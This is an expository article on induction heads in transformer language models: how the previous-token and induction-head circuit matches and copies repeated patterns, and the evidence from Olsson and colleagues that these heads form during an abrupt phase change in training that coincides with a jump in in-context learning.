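# Induction heads and the phase change in transformer training: a sudden change that produced a readable circuit

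## What is an induction head, and what question does its sudden appearance raise?

An induction head is a component of a language model that completes repeated patterns. When a text contains some item A followed by B, and A appears again later, the head finds the B that followed the earlier A and makes the model more likely to predict B again. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic first described these components in 2021. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reported that the heads form within one short stretch early in training, rather than gradually, and that models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text during the same stretch.

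Sudden changes like this worry people who work on AI safety because a harmful ability could appear the same way. Induction heads are unusual because researchers can explain what the sudden change produced, down to the individual parameters in the smallest models.

### A repeated name

The first paragraph of *Harry Potter* mentions the Dursley family several times. A language model processes text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and after every token it assigns a probability to each possible next one. In the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, "The Dursleys" takes up four tokens. The first time the name appears, a model has little basis for predicting the last of them. When the name appears again, a model that can find the earlier occurrence and copy what came next can predict that token correctly without having learned anything about the book or English surnames.

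Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions for this paragraph at the start and at the end of the stretch in which induction heads form. Most of the changes were on tokens that occur more than once. The last token of "The Dursleys" became much easier to predict. The paragraph also has "Mrs Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" first appears, and the model gave "Potter" a lower probability after the change than before. A rule that copies whatever followed "Mrs" last time would make this mistake, but a general improvement in the model's English would not obviously cause it. One paragraph of one novel is weak evidence, and Olsson and colleagues offer it only as an illustration.

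A token is "easier" to predict when the model's loss on it is lower, and "harder" when the loss is higher. The loss is −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is about 4.6 nats when p is 1%, 0.69 when p is 50%, and 0.1 when p is 90%. Training lowers the average loss over a very large amount of text. A difference in loss corresponds to a ratio of probabilities, so a drop of 0.4 nats means that the probability of the right token is about 1.5 times what it was (as a geometric average, if the drop is an average over many tokens).

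The copying rule works for any A and B. A model can also predict text from memorised statistics about which tokens tend to follow which, but those statistics don't cover a name that nobody has written before. Because each copied token becomes the starting point for the next step, the rule can reproduce whole passages. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head promotes "sat", then "on", and so on to the end of the sentence. Induction heads are named after inductive reasoning: B followed A before, so B will probably follow A again.

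### What a transformer consists of

A transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a stack of layers. At each token position, a vector called the residual stream runs through the whole stack. It starts as a representation of the token, and every layer reads from it and adds something to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes the stream at any depth as the starting representation plus everything that the components so far have written. This additive structure helps researchers analyze the model, because they can ask what a single component contributed to the sum.

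Two kinds of component write to the stream. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform it at each position separately, and attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head "attends" to the current and earlier positions by giving them weights that sum to one, and copies transformed information from them in proportion to those weights. The smallest model that Olsson and colleagues studied had 12 heads in a single layer, and the largest, with 13 billion parameters, had 1,600 across 40 layers. Some of their small models had no MLPs. Nobody would deploy these attention-only models, but they are far easier to analyse.

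A model's weights are the numbers that determine how each component transforms its input. Training adjusts them, and afterwards they stay fixed while people use the model. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from one point in training. Researchers compare checkpoints to find out when something formed, so the number of checkpoints limits how precisely they can date it. Olsson and colleagues kept 200 checkpoints of each small model but only 14 or 15 of each large one.

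Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a model computes its outputs, using its weights and internal activity as evidence. Behavioural testing, by contrast, uses only inputs and outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually study circuits, which are sets of components and the connections between them that together carry out an identifiable computation. An induction head is one half of such a circuit. The other half is a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which writes information about each token into the next position, where the induction head can search for it.

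To find out whether a component matters, researchers ablate it, which means removing or neutralising it, and see what the model does without it. Olsson and colleagues did this by replacing a head's output with zeros, and they compare the method to knocking out a gene. A head can affect the result through the information it supplies and through its influence on where later heads attend. In the version of the experiment they mainly report, they recorded all the attention patterns of the intact model and then forced the ablated model to use them. This isolates the effect of the information the head supplies, but misses any harm caused by changing where later heads attend.

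### How to recognise an induction head

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour, because its inner workings are very hard to read off the weights of a large model with MLPs. They use a text of random tokens followed by the same tokens in the same order. Grammar and general knowledge are useless there, and only the repetition can help the model predict the next token.

Suppose the same token stands at position i and again at a later position j. An induction head has two properties:

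- Prefix matching: at position j, the head attends to position i+1, where the token that followed last time stands.
- Copying: the head's output raises the model's score for that token as the next prediction.

In the sequence A B C A B, an induction head at the second B attends to C and makes C more likely to come next.

The prefix-matching score measures the first property. Olsson and colleagues drew 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and repeated the string four times. The score is the head's average attention from each token to the tokens that followed its earlier occurrences, averaged over ten such texts. It is close to zero for a head that attends elsewhere and approaches one as the head's attention concentrates on those tokens. A separate measure covers copying, because a head could attend to the right tokens without copying them.

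Real heads meet both conditions only to a degree, so their scores form a continuum, though a clear subset scores far above chance. The definition also doesn't specify how a head achieves the result, and two heads could pass the same test through different internal mechanisms. Limiting the definition to literal copying has an advantage, because Olsson and colleagues wanted to argue that these heads do much more, and they needed separate evidence to show it.

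### Two senses of in-context learning

The larger claim is about in-context learning, which means using information in the prompt to predict better, with no change to the weights. The term has two senses, and mixing them causes a good deal of confusion.

In the few-shot sense of in-context learning, a model learns a task from examples. Given a few English words with their French translations and then a new English word, the model supplies the French. GPT-3 made this sense famous in 2020, and it is the one most people have in mind. Researchers dispute whether the model learns anything new in such cases or only locates an ability it already had. In the broad sense, in-context learning means that later tokens in a text are easier to predict than earlier ones, because there is more text to go on. A recurring surname, a consistent style, or a topic that has become clear by the second page can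 all make later tokens easier to predict.

Olsson and colleagues chose the broad sense because it does not depend on a choice of tasks, though they acknowledge that it does not isolate any particular behaviour. The two senses correlate on average, but a result about one does not necessarily hold for the other. Barez and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which a different type of head comes to dominate few-shot learning, so the distinction affects how much induction heads can explain.

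The in-context learning score measures in-context learning in the broad sense. It is the model's average loss at the 50th token of a text minus its average loss at the 500th, and it shows, in nats, how much the model gained from the 450 tokens in between. (The formal definition in the 2022 paper subtracts in the opposite order, which reverses the sign.) By the 50th token the language and the type of document are usually clear, and the 500th is near the end of the 512-token samples that Olsson and colleagues used. They call the two positions somewhat arbitrary and report that other choices lead to the same conclusions.

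Because the score is a difference, it does not measure how good a model is overall. A model whose loss falls from 3.0 to 2.6 nats and a much better one whose loss falls from 2.0 to 1.6 both score 0.4. The score can even rise when a model gets worse. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that ablating most of the heads that are not induction heads appeared to increase it. Their explanation is that some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of language or from the context, so damaging the general knowledge leaves more for the context to contribute. A jump in the score therefore shows that the model's predictions benefit more from context, not necessarily that the model is more capable overall.

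### From one episode to a general question

In the 2022 experiments, the score rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, as the induction heads formed. Olsson and colleagues call this window the phase change and compare it to ice melting. The comparison is loose, and the term doesn't refer to a phase transition in the physicist's sense. The episode is relevant to safety because other abilities, such as adding multi-digit numbers, also sometimes appear abruptly as models train or grow, and an undesired behaviour might do so too.

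Suppose a research team understands how a model works, and then, within a short window of further training, the model gains a new ability. The team's findings describe the model before that window and may not apply to it afterwards. A general version of this worry, the obsolescence claim, is that a sharp gain in capability makes earlier mechanistic findings about a model useless. If that were true, mechanistic interpretability would fail exactly when people most needed it. Barez and colleagues give the worry some support. They caution that an explanation validated at one checkpoint may not apply to other checkpoints of the same model, and that behavioural tests of intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model when an ability can appear after a little more training.

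The phase change is a chance to examine the claim on a case where researchers know a great deal about both the jump and its product. The claim bundles together three questions:

- Can a sudden change produce a mechanism that people can read?
- Does a mechanism, once people have read it, stay valid with more training, larger models and new architectures?
- Do findings made before a sudden change survive it?

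These questions can have different answers. Induction heads are the natural place to look for evidence on readability, since Olsson and colleagues knew of no earlier phase change in machine learning that had a mechanistic explanation. But a readable new mechanism is no evidence that earlier findings still hold. If new mechanisms are readable but earlier findings no longer hold, interpretability remains possible, but researchers have to start over after every jump. That would take a lot of work, though it would not be futile. Starting over does not help if the new mechanisms are unreadable.

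Barez and colleagues report that the components carrying out an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm persists. A description of the algorithm would then remain accurate even after one that names particular heads had gone out of date.

Models predict text long before they have induction heads, at first largely from token frequencies, and researchers could map the mechanisms that do this. How much of that map remains useful after the jump depends on whether the new heads replace those mechanisms, override them or add to them. The residual stream allows addition, since a new head can write its output without erasing what other components wrote. But training can still alter the old components while it builds the new ones.

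## How does the circuit complete a repeated pattern?

An induction head finds the position to copy from by comparing the current token with what the previous-token head wrote at earlier positions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues worked this out for a two-layer attention-only model in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), largely by multiplying the model's weight matrices together and inspecting the products.

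### What a single head computes

A head has four weight matrices, Q, K, V and O. Let xⱼ be the residual stream at position j. To determine what position i reads, the head turns xᵢ into a query, Qxᵢ, and turns the stream at every position up to i into a key, Kxⱼ. The attention score is the dot product of the two, which is large when they point in the same direction:

score(i, j) = (Qxᵢ) · (Kxⱼ) = xᵢᵀ (QᵀK) xⱼ

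A function called the softmax converts the scores into attention weights:

attention(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(score(i, k)), with k running from 1 to i

The head then adds a weighted sum to the stream at position i:

output(i) = Σⱼ attention(i, j) × (OV) xⱼ

Q and K affect a head's output only through the product QᵀK, and V and O only through OV. Elhage and colleagues therefore split each head into a query-key (QK) circuit, which determines where the head reads, and an output-value (OV) circuit, which determines what it writes after reading there. Researchers can study the two separately.

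In the first layer, xⱼ holds little more than the token at position j. In the second layer, it also holds what the first-layer heads wrote there, so a second-layer head can compute its query, key or value from their output. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition. In their two-layer model, V-composition had little effect on the loss, and the basic induction circuit uses K-composition.

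### A six-token example

Suppose each word and punctuation mark in "Mr D was late . Mr" is one token. The model has to predict the seventh token, and "D" is the natural guess if the pattern repeats.

In the first layer, the previous-token head attends one position back and copies that token's identity forward. It writes the copy into a different part of the residual stream from the one that holds the position's own token, so the two don't overwrite each other. Position 2 now holds both "D" and the information that "Mr" came before it. In the second layer, the induction head's query at position 6 encodes "Mr", while its keys encode the preceding tokens. Only position 2 matches. Suppose a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0:

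| Position | Token | Preceding token, as the key encodes it | Score | Attention from position 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mr | none | 0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | D | Mr | 5 | 97% |
| 3 | was | D | 0 | 0.7% |
| 4 | late | was | 0 | 0.7% |
| 5 | . | late | 0 | 0.7% |
| 6 | Mr | . | 0 | 0.7% |

The 97% is e⁵ / (e⁵ + 5), or 148.4 / 153.4. With a match score of 1, position 2 would receive e / (e + 5), about 35%. With a score of 0 it would receive one sixth, about 17%, the same as every other position.

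The OV circuit now copies "D" from position 2. The preceding token contributed to the key but is not part of the output. The head's output raises the logit of "D", which is the number the model converts into the token's probability. If full attention to "D" would raise its logit by 4, then 97%, 35% and 17% attention raise it by about 3.9, 1.4 and 0.7. This multiplies the odds of "D" against a token the head doesn't copy by about 48, 4 and 2.

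A longer text requires a stronger match. Among 500 positions, a score of 5 would give the matching position only 23% of the attention, and getting back to 97% would take a score of about 9.6. When there is no match, the heads that Elhage and colleagues examined attend to a special token at the start of the text. There is very little to copy from that token, so the heads have almost no effect.

The formulas don't favor any one match when there are several. In "Mr D met Mr P . Mr", the tokens at positions 2 and 5 ("D" and "P") both follow "Mr", and with equal scores of 5, each gets 49% of the attention. Saanum (2025) found that trained heads break such ties in different ways in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Some heads prefer the latest candidate, some prefer the earliest, and some use the tokens before the match to choose.

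### Why one layer is not enough

Without a previous-token head, the key at position 2 could encode "D" and perhaps the position number, but nothing about "Mr". As *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains the need for two layers, B and the second A share no information to begin with. A query for "Mr" would match positions 1 and 6, where "Mr" itself stands, and copying from there would predict "Mr Mr". A first-layer head can attend to the previous position, because that depends only on position numbers. It can't make its score for position j depend on which token stands at position j−1. (Olsson and colleagues later got around the limit by altering the architecture so that each key blends in the preceding token.)

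One-layer models also copy, but more crudely. Their heads use statistics learned in training to attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, and raise the probability of those tokens. Elhage and colleagues found a case that looks a lot like induction. Their tokeniser turns "Ralph" into one token after a space but into "R" and "alph" otherwise, and some one-layer heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph". The weights have to store that association for each such name, whereas the two-layer circuit works even on names that weren't in its training data.

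Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove, in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, that a one-layer transformer needs a size at least proportional to n to solve the task on texts of length n. They measure size as the number of heads times the width of the vectors times the bits of precision. For a two-layer transformer, a size proportional to log n is enough.

The proof treats the model as a communication channel. Alice has k bits, and Bob wants one of them. They interleave her bits with k symbols of his, which are all zeros except for a "?" just before the bit he wants. They then add another "?" at the end, so that induction from it gives that bit. But a one-layer head outputs a weighted average over positions, so Alice can summarize her half of the text as one average and one total weight per head, without knowing which bit Bob wants. If the model always answers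 correctly, this short summary must contain all k bits, which is possible only if the model is large. The theorem allows any positional encoding and any processing after the attention layer, so an MLP would not help. It does not rule out an enormous one-layer model, or one that handles only short texts.

### Reading the circuit from the weights

The account so far makes two predictions about an induction head's weights. To state them, let E be the matrix that turns tokens into vectors at the bottom of the model, and U the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits.

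The first prediction is that tokens in a copying head should mostly raise their own logits. The matrix U(OV)E has a row and a column for every vocabulary token, and it gives the effect of reading one token on the logit of another. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarise it by its eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. A copying matrix should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues, while a random matrix has about as many negative ones as positive ones.

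Prefix matching should show up in the QK circuit. If P is the OV matrix of the previous-token head, then Eᵀ(QᵀK)PE is another token-by-token table. It gives the part of the attention score that comes from comparing the current token with the token *before* the one the head might attend to. The eigenvalues should again be mostly positive, since each token should match itself.

Elhage and colleagues plotted the heads of their two-layer model by both measures, and all the induction heads were strongly positive on both. They had first noticed these heads by their large K-composition, so they considered whether the test was circular. But a large interaction between two heads could just as well have had negative eigenvalues, and nothing in the selection favoured heads that copy.

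The statistic doesn't prove that a head copies. The matrix with rows (−1, 3) and (−2, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet the −1 on its diagonal means that the first token lowers its own logit. In their small attention-only models, however, Olsson and colleagues found that a head's behavioural copying score correlated well with the eigenvalues of its copying matrix, and its behavioural prefix-matching score with the sum of the eigenvalues of the previous-token term. The second eigenvalue measure depends on attention patterns as well as weights, because they identified the previous-token heads from where heads attend on a sample text.

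Elhage and colleagues also corrected one of their results. A bug in their software had hidden some of the composition in the two-layer model. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also use an additional first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens. The previous-token head remained as important as before, but the circuit had more inputs than the minimal version.

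### How much the simple account leaves out

One way to test the whole account is to replace a head's attention with the pattern the theory predicts. Removing the head raises the loss, and the test measures how much of that increase the replacement avoids. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported such a test in a comment printed with the 2022 paper. Redwood had reliably found previous-token heads and induction heads in two-layer attention-only models, often one of each.

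For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to the token after an exact earlier match, and to the first token of the text) recovered about 65%. Extending the rule to longer matches, so that after A B the head attends to the C in an earlier A B C, recovered a further 10%. About a quarter of the head's contribution therefore came from attention that neither rule describes. The test left the head's own OV circuit in place, so it checked where the head reads but not what it writes.

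Redwood's later and stricter test, in *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, looked at the information going into the head. The method takes every path through the model that a hypothesis calls unimportant and feeds it activations from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should stay the same. On tokens chosen because induction tends to help there, giving the induction heads of a two-layer model entirely the wrong text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The percentages below are shares of that gap, with the head's query, key and value inputs tested separately and then together:

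| What the hypothesis counts as relevant | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account: the token itself for query and value, the previous-token head for the key | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the other first-layer heads, with attention that ignores the text's content | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens for query and key | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
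| Also three heads that attend to copies of the current token, treated as reading only that token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The simple account does worst on the query. Several first-layer heads attend mostly to the current token, or to identical tokens earlier on, and write a transformed version of it into the residual stream. The induction head's weights were trained with those extra copies present, so replacing them with material from another text gives the head a query that is partly about the wrong token. The account also leaves out details that have more to do with the algorithm itself, such as matching on two or three tokens, which gives better evidence than matching on one. When Redwood described the test to some of the 2022 paper's authors, their guesses were close to the low figure it found.

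Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, used a stricter measure, also on a two-layer model. They compared losses token by token, so errors that lower the loss on one token couldn't cancel errors that raise it on another. The minimal circuit explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect, and 48.6% after they allowed for first-layer heads that restate a token at its own position. These figures aren't directly comparable with each other or with Redwood's original 65%, because each test replaces different things and counts errors differently.

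The heads in these small models also have limited capacity. They typically work with vectors of 64 numbers, so the matching table has a rank of at most 64, far too low for an exact identity table over 50,000 tokens. The head has to compress tokens so that each one matches itself better than it matches others. *How do induction heads actually work in transformers with finite capacity?* argues that this compression must be surprisingly efficient for induction to work for every A and B. Its quick experiments on a two-layer model suggest that the ideal mechanism is incomplete, and neither of the two detailed hypotheses it proposes fits the results well.

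The two-head account explains why "D" becomes likely after the second "Mr". The refinements add inputs to the comparison but keep the same algorithm of matching and copying. However, the simple account falls short by about a third to nearly three quarters, depending on the test, when used to predict how strongly a head will respond to a new text. The better hypotheses are neither fully specific nor fully understandable to humans, according to the causal-scrubbing post.

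### Passing positions instead of tokens

The same behaviour can come from a different circuit. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, adds a vector for each position to the residual stream, so heads can copy positions. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that some of its induction heads use this position information.

In the "Mr D" text, an earlier head, known as a duplicate-token head, would attend from position 6 back to position 1, which holds the same token, and copy that token's *position*, "1", into the stream at position 6. The induction head's query would shift this by one and match the key of position 2, and the head would copy "D" as before. If the position vectors are made of sine waves, a weight matrix can easily perform the shift, because moving one place along the text rotates the position vector.

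This is Q-composition, since the earlier head's output goes into the query. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) explains that the earlier head passes on a token's identity in K-composition and a location in Q-composition. The models that Elhage and colleagues and Olsson and colleagues trained can't use the position-passing version, because they add position only to queries and keys, not to the residual stream. Rotary encoding, a popular alternative, also keeps position out of the stream.

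The evidence on GPT-2 is less direct than the evidence on the two-layer models. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which traced how GPT-2 small picks out the indirect object of a sentence, found two duplicate-token heads that attend strongly to earlier copies of the current token. It hypothesised that these heads copy positions, but did not check this against their weights. It also found induction heads that work with previous-token heads through K-composition, and *Talking Heads* (2024) examines one such pair in GPT-2. Both implementations thus seem to exist in the same model.

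A test on repeated random tokens can't tell the two circuits apart, since both attend to the same place and copy the same token. *Some common confusion about induction heads* says that readers often miss this. The mechanistic definition comes from toy models, but the behavioural one applies to models of any size, so many people wrongly conclude that researchers have worked out the mechanism in large models. According to *Universal Response* (2024), nobody had yet scaled such circuit decompositions to larger models with many layers.

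### From exact to approximate matches

Attention scores compare vectors, so a query built from one token will partly match a key built from another if the two tokens have similar representations. Literal repetition is the special case in which the match is perfect. The same circuit could also complete A with B after seeing only a similar pair, A* and B*. In its replication, Redwood found a modest version of this in two-layer models, where the induction head's OV circuit copied tokens but also did some fuzzy matching of tokens with related meanings.

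Olsson and colleagues looked for stronger cases in their 13-billion-parameter model and found a head that helps to translate between English, French and German. As the model translates a sentence, the head attends to the word in the earlier version that should be translated next, moving out of sequence where the word order differs. On random tokens it behaves as an induction head, with a prefix-matching score of 0.85. Its copying score is only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that copies literally. Even when it attends to the right word, it doesn't always raise the logit of the translation. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further.

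Another head, with a prefix-matching score of 0.94, handles an invented classification task. Each line has two words, such as a month and an animal or a colour and an animal, followed by a number for the category of that pairing. At "January bird" the head attends mainly to "April fish", an earlier line with the same structure, rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word. Across similar problems, it put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions. The four categories appeared in random order, so attention spread evenly over the earlier lines would have put about 25% there.

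All of this evidence comes from behaviour. Olsson and colleagues propose that such heads run the same match-and-copy operation on richer material. For example, earlier layers might represent an English word and its French equivalent in nearly the same way, so the head would match them as if they were one token. They did not confirm this from the weights, and a few hand-picked heads can't show how common it is. A later paper, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, suggests that some heads copy single tokens while others appear to carry the representation of a whole word. It identifies the second kind by transplanting a head's output into another text and checking whether this makes the word's later tokens more likely, as well as the next one.

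## What was observed when the circuit formed?

The weights of a finished model can show how an induction circuit works, but not when it formed or what else changed at the time. To find out, Olsson and colleagues took the same measurements at each saved checkpoint from the training of 34 transformers and looked for changes that happened together.

### The models

The small models came in two series, one with MLPs and one without, each ranging from one to six layers. Each small model trained on about 10 billion tokens in 10,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 50 steps. Six full-scale models ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Anthropic also used the full-scale models for other projects. They have only 14 or 15 checkpoints each because these were saved at doubling intervals (after 32 steps, 64, 128 and so on).

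The rest were variants of the small models. Some were trained only on internet books instead of the usual mixture of web pages, books and code, and a few had a modified attention mechanism that makes induction easier.

### What changed in the window

Olsson and colleagues defined the window by how fast the in-context learning score was changing. They found that several other measurements also changed abruptly during that window.

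The score rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. The paper reports that over 75% of the final amount formed in the window, which fits those figures only if the score started at 0.1 or lower. The jump doesn't depend on choosing the 50th and 500th tokens for the comparison. Before the window, a model's loss largely stopped falling around the 50th token of a text, so further context barely helped. Afterwards, the loss kept falling well past that point.

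In the same window, the prefix-matching scores of some heads rose sharply. In the small attention-only models, these heads were in the last layer. In the small models with MLPs and five or six layers, they were more often in the second-to-last layer. In the two largest models, most of them were in the first half of the layers.

The training loss also has a "bump" there, a short stretch in which it falls faster than before or after, though it never rises. Over the rest of training, it falls more and more slowly. The curve averages over many thousands of tokens, so the effect of a new skill such as arithmetic would be far too small to see. A visible bump means that predictions changed on a large share of ordinary text.

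To see how the models changed during training, Olsson and colleagues picked one token from each of 10,000 texts and recorded the loss on every token at each checkpoint. Each checkpoint is a point in a 10,000-dimensional space, and training traces a path through that space. Two models with the same average loss can be far apart if they do well on different tokens. Principal component analysis, a standard method for reducing the number of dimensions, finds the two directions in which the points spread out most. The path of every model with more than one layer, plotted on those two directions, turns sharply in the window when induction heads form.

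Some predictions got worse, such as "Mrs Potter" in the *Harry Potter* paragraph, where the repetition breaks. The average loss still fell faster than usual, so in ordinary text the repetitions that hold must lower the loss more than the ones that fail raise it.

In one-layer models, the score never rises much, no head becomes an induction head, and the loss curve has no bump. The loss curves of the deeper small models first separate from the one-layer curve during the window.

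One further change has no explanation. If the models are ranked by how fast their loss is falling, the order of small and large models reverses at the phase change. (The paper contradicts itself about which of them learn faster beforehand.)

The paper also gives two different ranges for when the phase change occurs. Its main text puts the window at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, but its details on the small models put their phase change at roughly 1 to 3 billion. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites the lower range. The discrepancy matters little for whether the changes coincide within a model, but it does affect which features of the training schedule could have caused them.

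### Nearly the same score at every size

After the phase change, the score stays at about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model, even with much more training. This is odd, since most things in machine learning improve with size and training. To check whether their choice of token positions was responsible, Olsson and colleagues compared the loss at the last token of an 8,192-token context with the loss at various earlier tokens. The differences still varied only slightly between models.

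Large models predict better than small ones at every position, but they gain most of this advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. After that, models of all sizes lower their loss by a similar amount. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which introduced the method of comparing losses by position, had already reported that larger models improve faster on early tokens. Larger models seem to need less context to detect a pattern. They may also have learned more about the world, so they can predict more from the opening words.

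A larger model probably needs more ability to reach the same score. It starts from a lower loss, so it has already used the easy clues, and the remaining ones are likely to be harder to extract. Olsson and colleagues could not explain why the increases in ability and difficulty cancel out so neatly.

A model could keep replacing the mechanisms behind its 0.4 nats without changing the score, so the flat line is poor evidence that nothing changes after the window. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses a version of the same score. To prevent one misreading of it, the paper separately reports how much a model improves on its predictions for early tokens and how well it predicts at each position compared with a standard model of the same size.

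### Making induction easier

The evidence so far shows only that these changes happened together. Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily, and checked whether in-context learning changed as well.

The "smeared key" architecture puts the preceding token into the keys directly, so an induction head no longer needs an earlier layer. For each head h, the key at position j becomes a blend of two ordinary keys:

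new kⱼ = σ(αʰ) kⱼ + (1 − σ(αʰ)) kⱼ₋₁

Here αʰ is a single number the model learns in training, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If σ(αʰ) is 1, the head works as usual. If it is 0, the head uses only the previous position's key. The first token of a text has no predecessor, so it keeps its ordinary key.

Suppose "Mr D" appears in the middle of a text, and a head has learned a σ(αʰ) of 0.1. The key at "D" is then 90% "Mr" and 10% "D". Suppose also that a query for "Mr" would score 5 against a pure "Mr" key and 0 against any other. That query scores 4.5 at "D" and 0.5 at the earlier "Mr". After the softmax, "D" gets about 55 times as much attention as that "Mr", so the head can copy "D". A one-layer model with 12 heads needs only 12 extra parameters for this.

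If induction heads are the main source of the jump, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and a deeper one might go through it earlier. If they are only one of several sources, only part of the improvement should shift. The one-layer model did acquire in-context learning, while an otherwise identical model with ordinary keys did not. The two-layer model with smeared keys acquired it earlier than its ordinary counterpart.

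Barez and colleagues explain that removing heads from a finished model (ablation) shows only that a behaviour depends on a head at one checkpoint. Showing that the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop requires interfering with that formation.

The intervention does not target induction alone, because it gives every head access to the preceding token, which a head could use for other things. The paper's main text also overstates the scope of the result. It reports earlier in-context learning in "two-layer and larger models", but the smeared-key models had only one or two layers. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and that larger models may have other mechanisms. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) later took up the idea as a way to build better models. It also looks for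 a slight adjustment to attention that lets a single layer perform induction.

### Removing heads one at a time

The strongest evidence comes from ablation. Olsson and colleagues removed one head at a time from the small models at every checkpoint, more than 50,000 times in all, and measured the effect on the in-context learning score. Induction heads accounted for almost all of the score in the attention-only models from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

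They also compared the effect of removing each head with the phase change as a whole. They subtracted the 10,000 token losses at the start of the window from those at the end and scaled the result to length one. This gives the direction, d, in which the model's predictions moved. Removing a head h changes the same losses by rₕ. If the dot product d · rₕ is negative, removing the head moves the predictions back towards where they were before the window.

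An example with two tokens instead of 10,000 shows how the calculation works. Suppose that during the window the loss on a repeated name falls by 2 nats, and the loss on a broken repetition like "Mrs Potter" rises by 0.5. The direction d is then (−0.97, 0.24). If removing a head raises the first loss by 1 and lowers the second by 0.2, the dot product is about −1.02. Both tokens contribute to it, so the measure counts a head's part in the new mistakes as well as the new successes. For induction heads the dot product was negative, which means that removing them moved the losses in the opposite direction to the phase change.

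Ablation is easy to interpret in an attention-only model because the final logits are, apart from a rescaling, a sum of terms. One term depends only on the current token and all the others pass through attention heads, so in-context learning must come from the heads. If the attention patterns are frozen, removing a head only subtracts the terms that pass through it.

MLPs make it harder to measure a head's contribution by removing it. Removing a head can disrupt an MLP by shifting its inputs, even if the head did nothing useful. An MLP may also use two heads but work well enough with one, so removing either seems harmless. Redundancy among heads causes a similar problem in any of the models, because the experiment removed only one head at a time.

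A few results don't fit the pattern. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one of the induction heads changes the score in the opposite direction from removing the others. The four-layer model with MLPs has no heads that stand out as clearly as those in the other models. In the second half of training, the six-layer attention-only model develops a head that is not an induction head, yet removing it has an effect much like reversing the phase change. Olsson and colleagues list these as open questions.

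They ran no ablations on the full-scale models because of the compute required, so the most direct test is missing for the models that most resemble those in actual use. Each removal meant running the model on 10,000 texts, and larger models have both more heads to remove and more parameters. The 13-billion-parameter model has 50 times as many heads as the 13-million-parameter one and about 1,000 times as many parameters, so a full set of ablations at one checkpoint would take about 50,000 times as much compute. (The paper's own rule of thumb, that the compute needed grows as the 1.33 power of model size, gives about 10,000 times.)

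### How strong the evidence is

Olsson and colleagues grade their own evidence, separately for small and large models and for two claims: that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning, and that they contribute most of it. These are their grades for the second claim:

| Evidence | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form as the score jumps | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
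| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing the heads lowers the score | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
| Some induction heads match abstract patterns | None | None | Plausibility |
| The weights reveal how the heads work | Weak, mechanistic | None | None |
| Large models resemble small ones | None | None | Analogy |
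| Overall | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For the first claim, the overall grade is "strong, causal" for both kinds of small model and "medium, correlational and mechanistic" for large ones. The grades for small models seem fair. For large models, the architectural experiment seems to deserve less than its "weak" grade, since no smeared-key model had more than two layers. The case that induction heads cause most in-context learning in large models then rests almost entirely on the heads forming at the same time as in-context learning improves, which has several possible explanations.

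The training schedule is one possible cause of the phase change. The paper's details on the small models show that the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the weights is, was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens. That is inside the phase change window of 1 to 3 billion tokens, although the paper says the window doesn't match any scheduled change. Weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) changed at about 5 billion tokens, well after the window. The rising learning rate could have influenced the exact timing, but it can't be the whole cause, because the one-layer models followed the same schedule and showed no phase change, and smeared keys moved the change earlier without altering the schedule.

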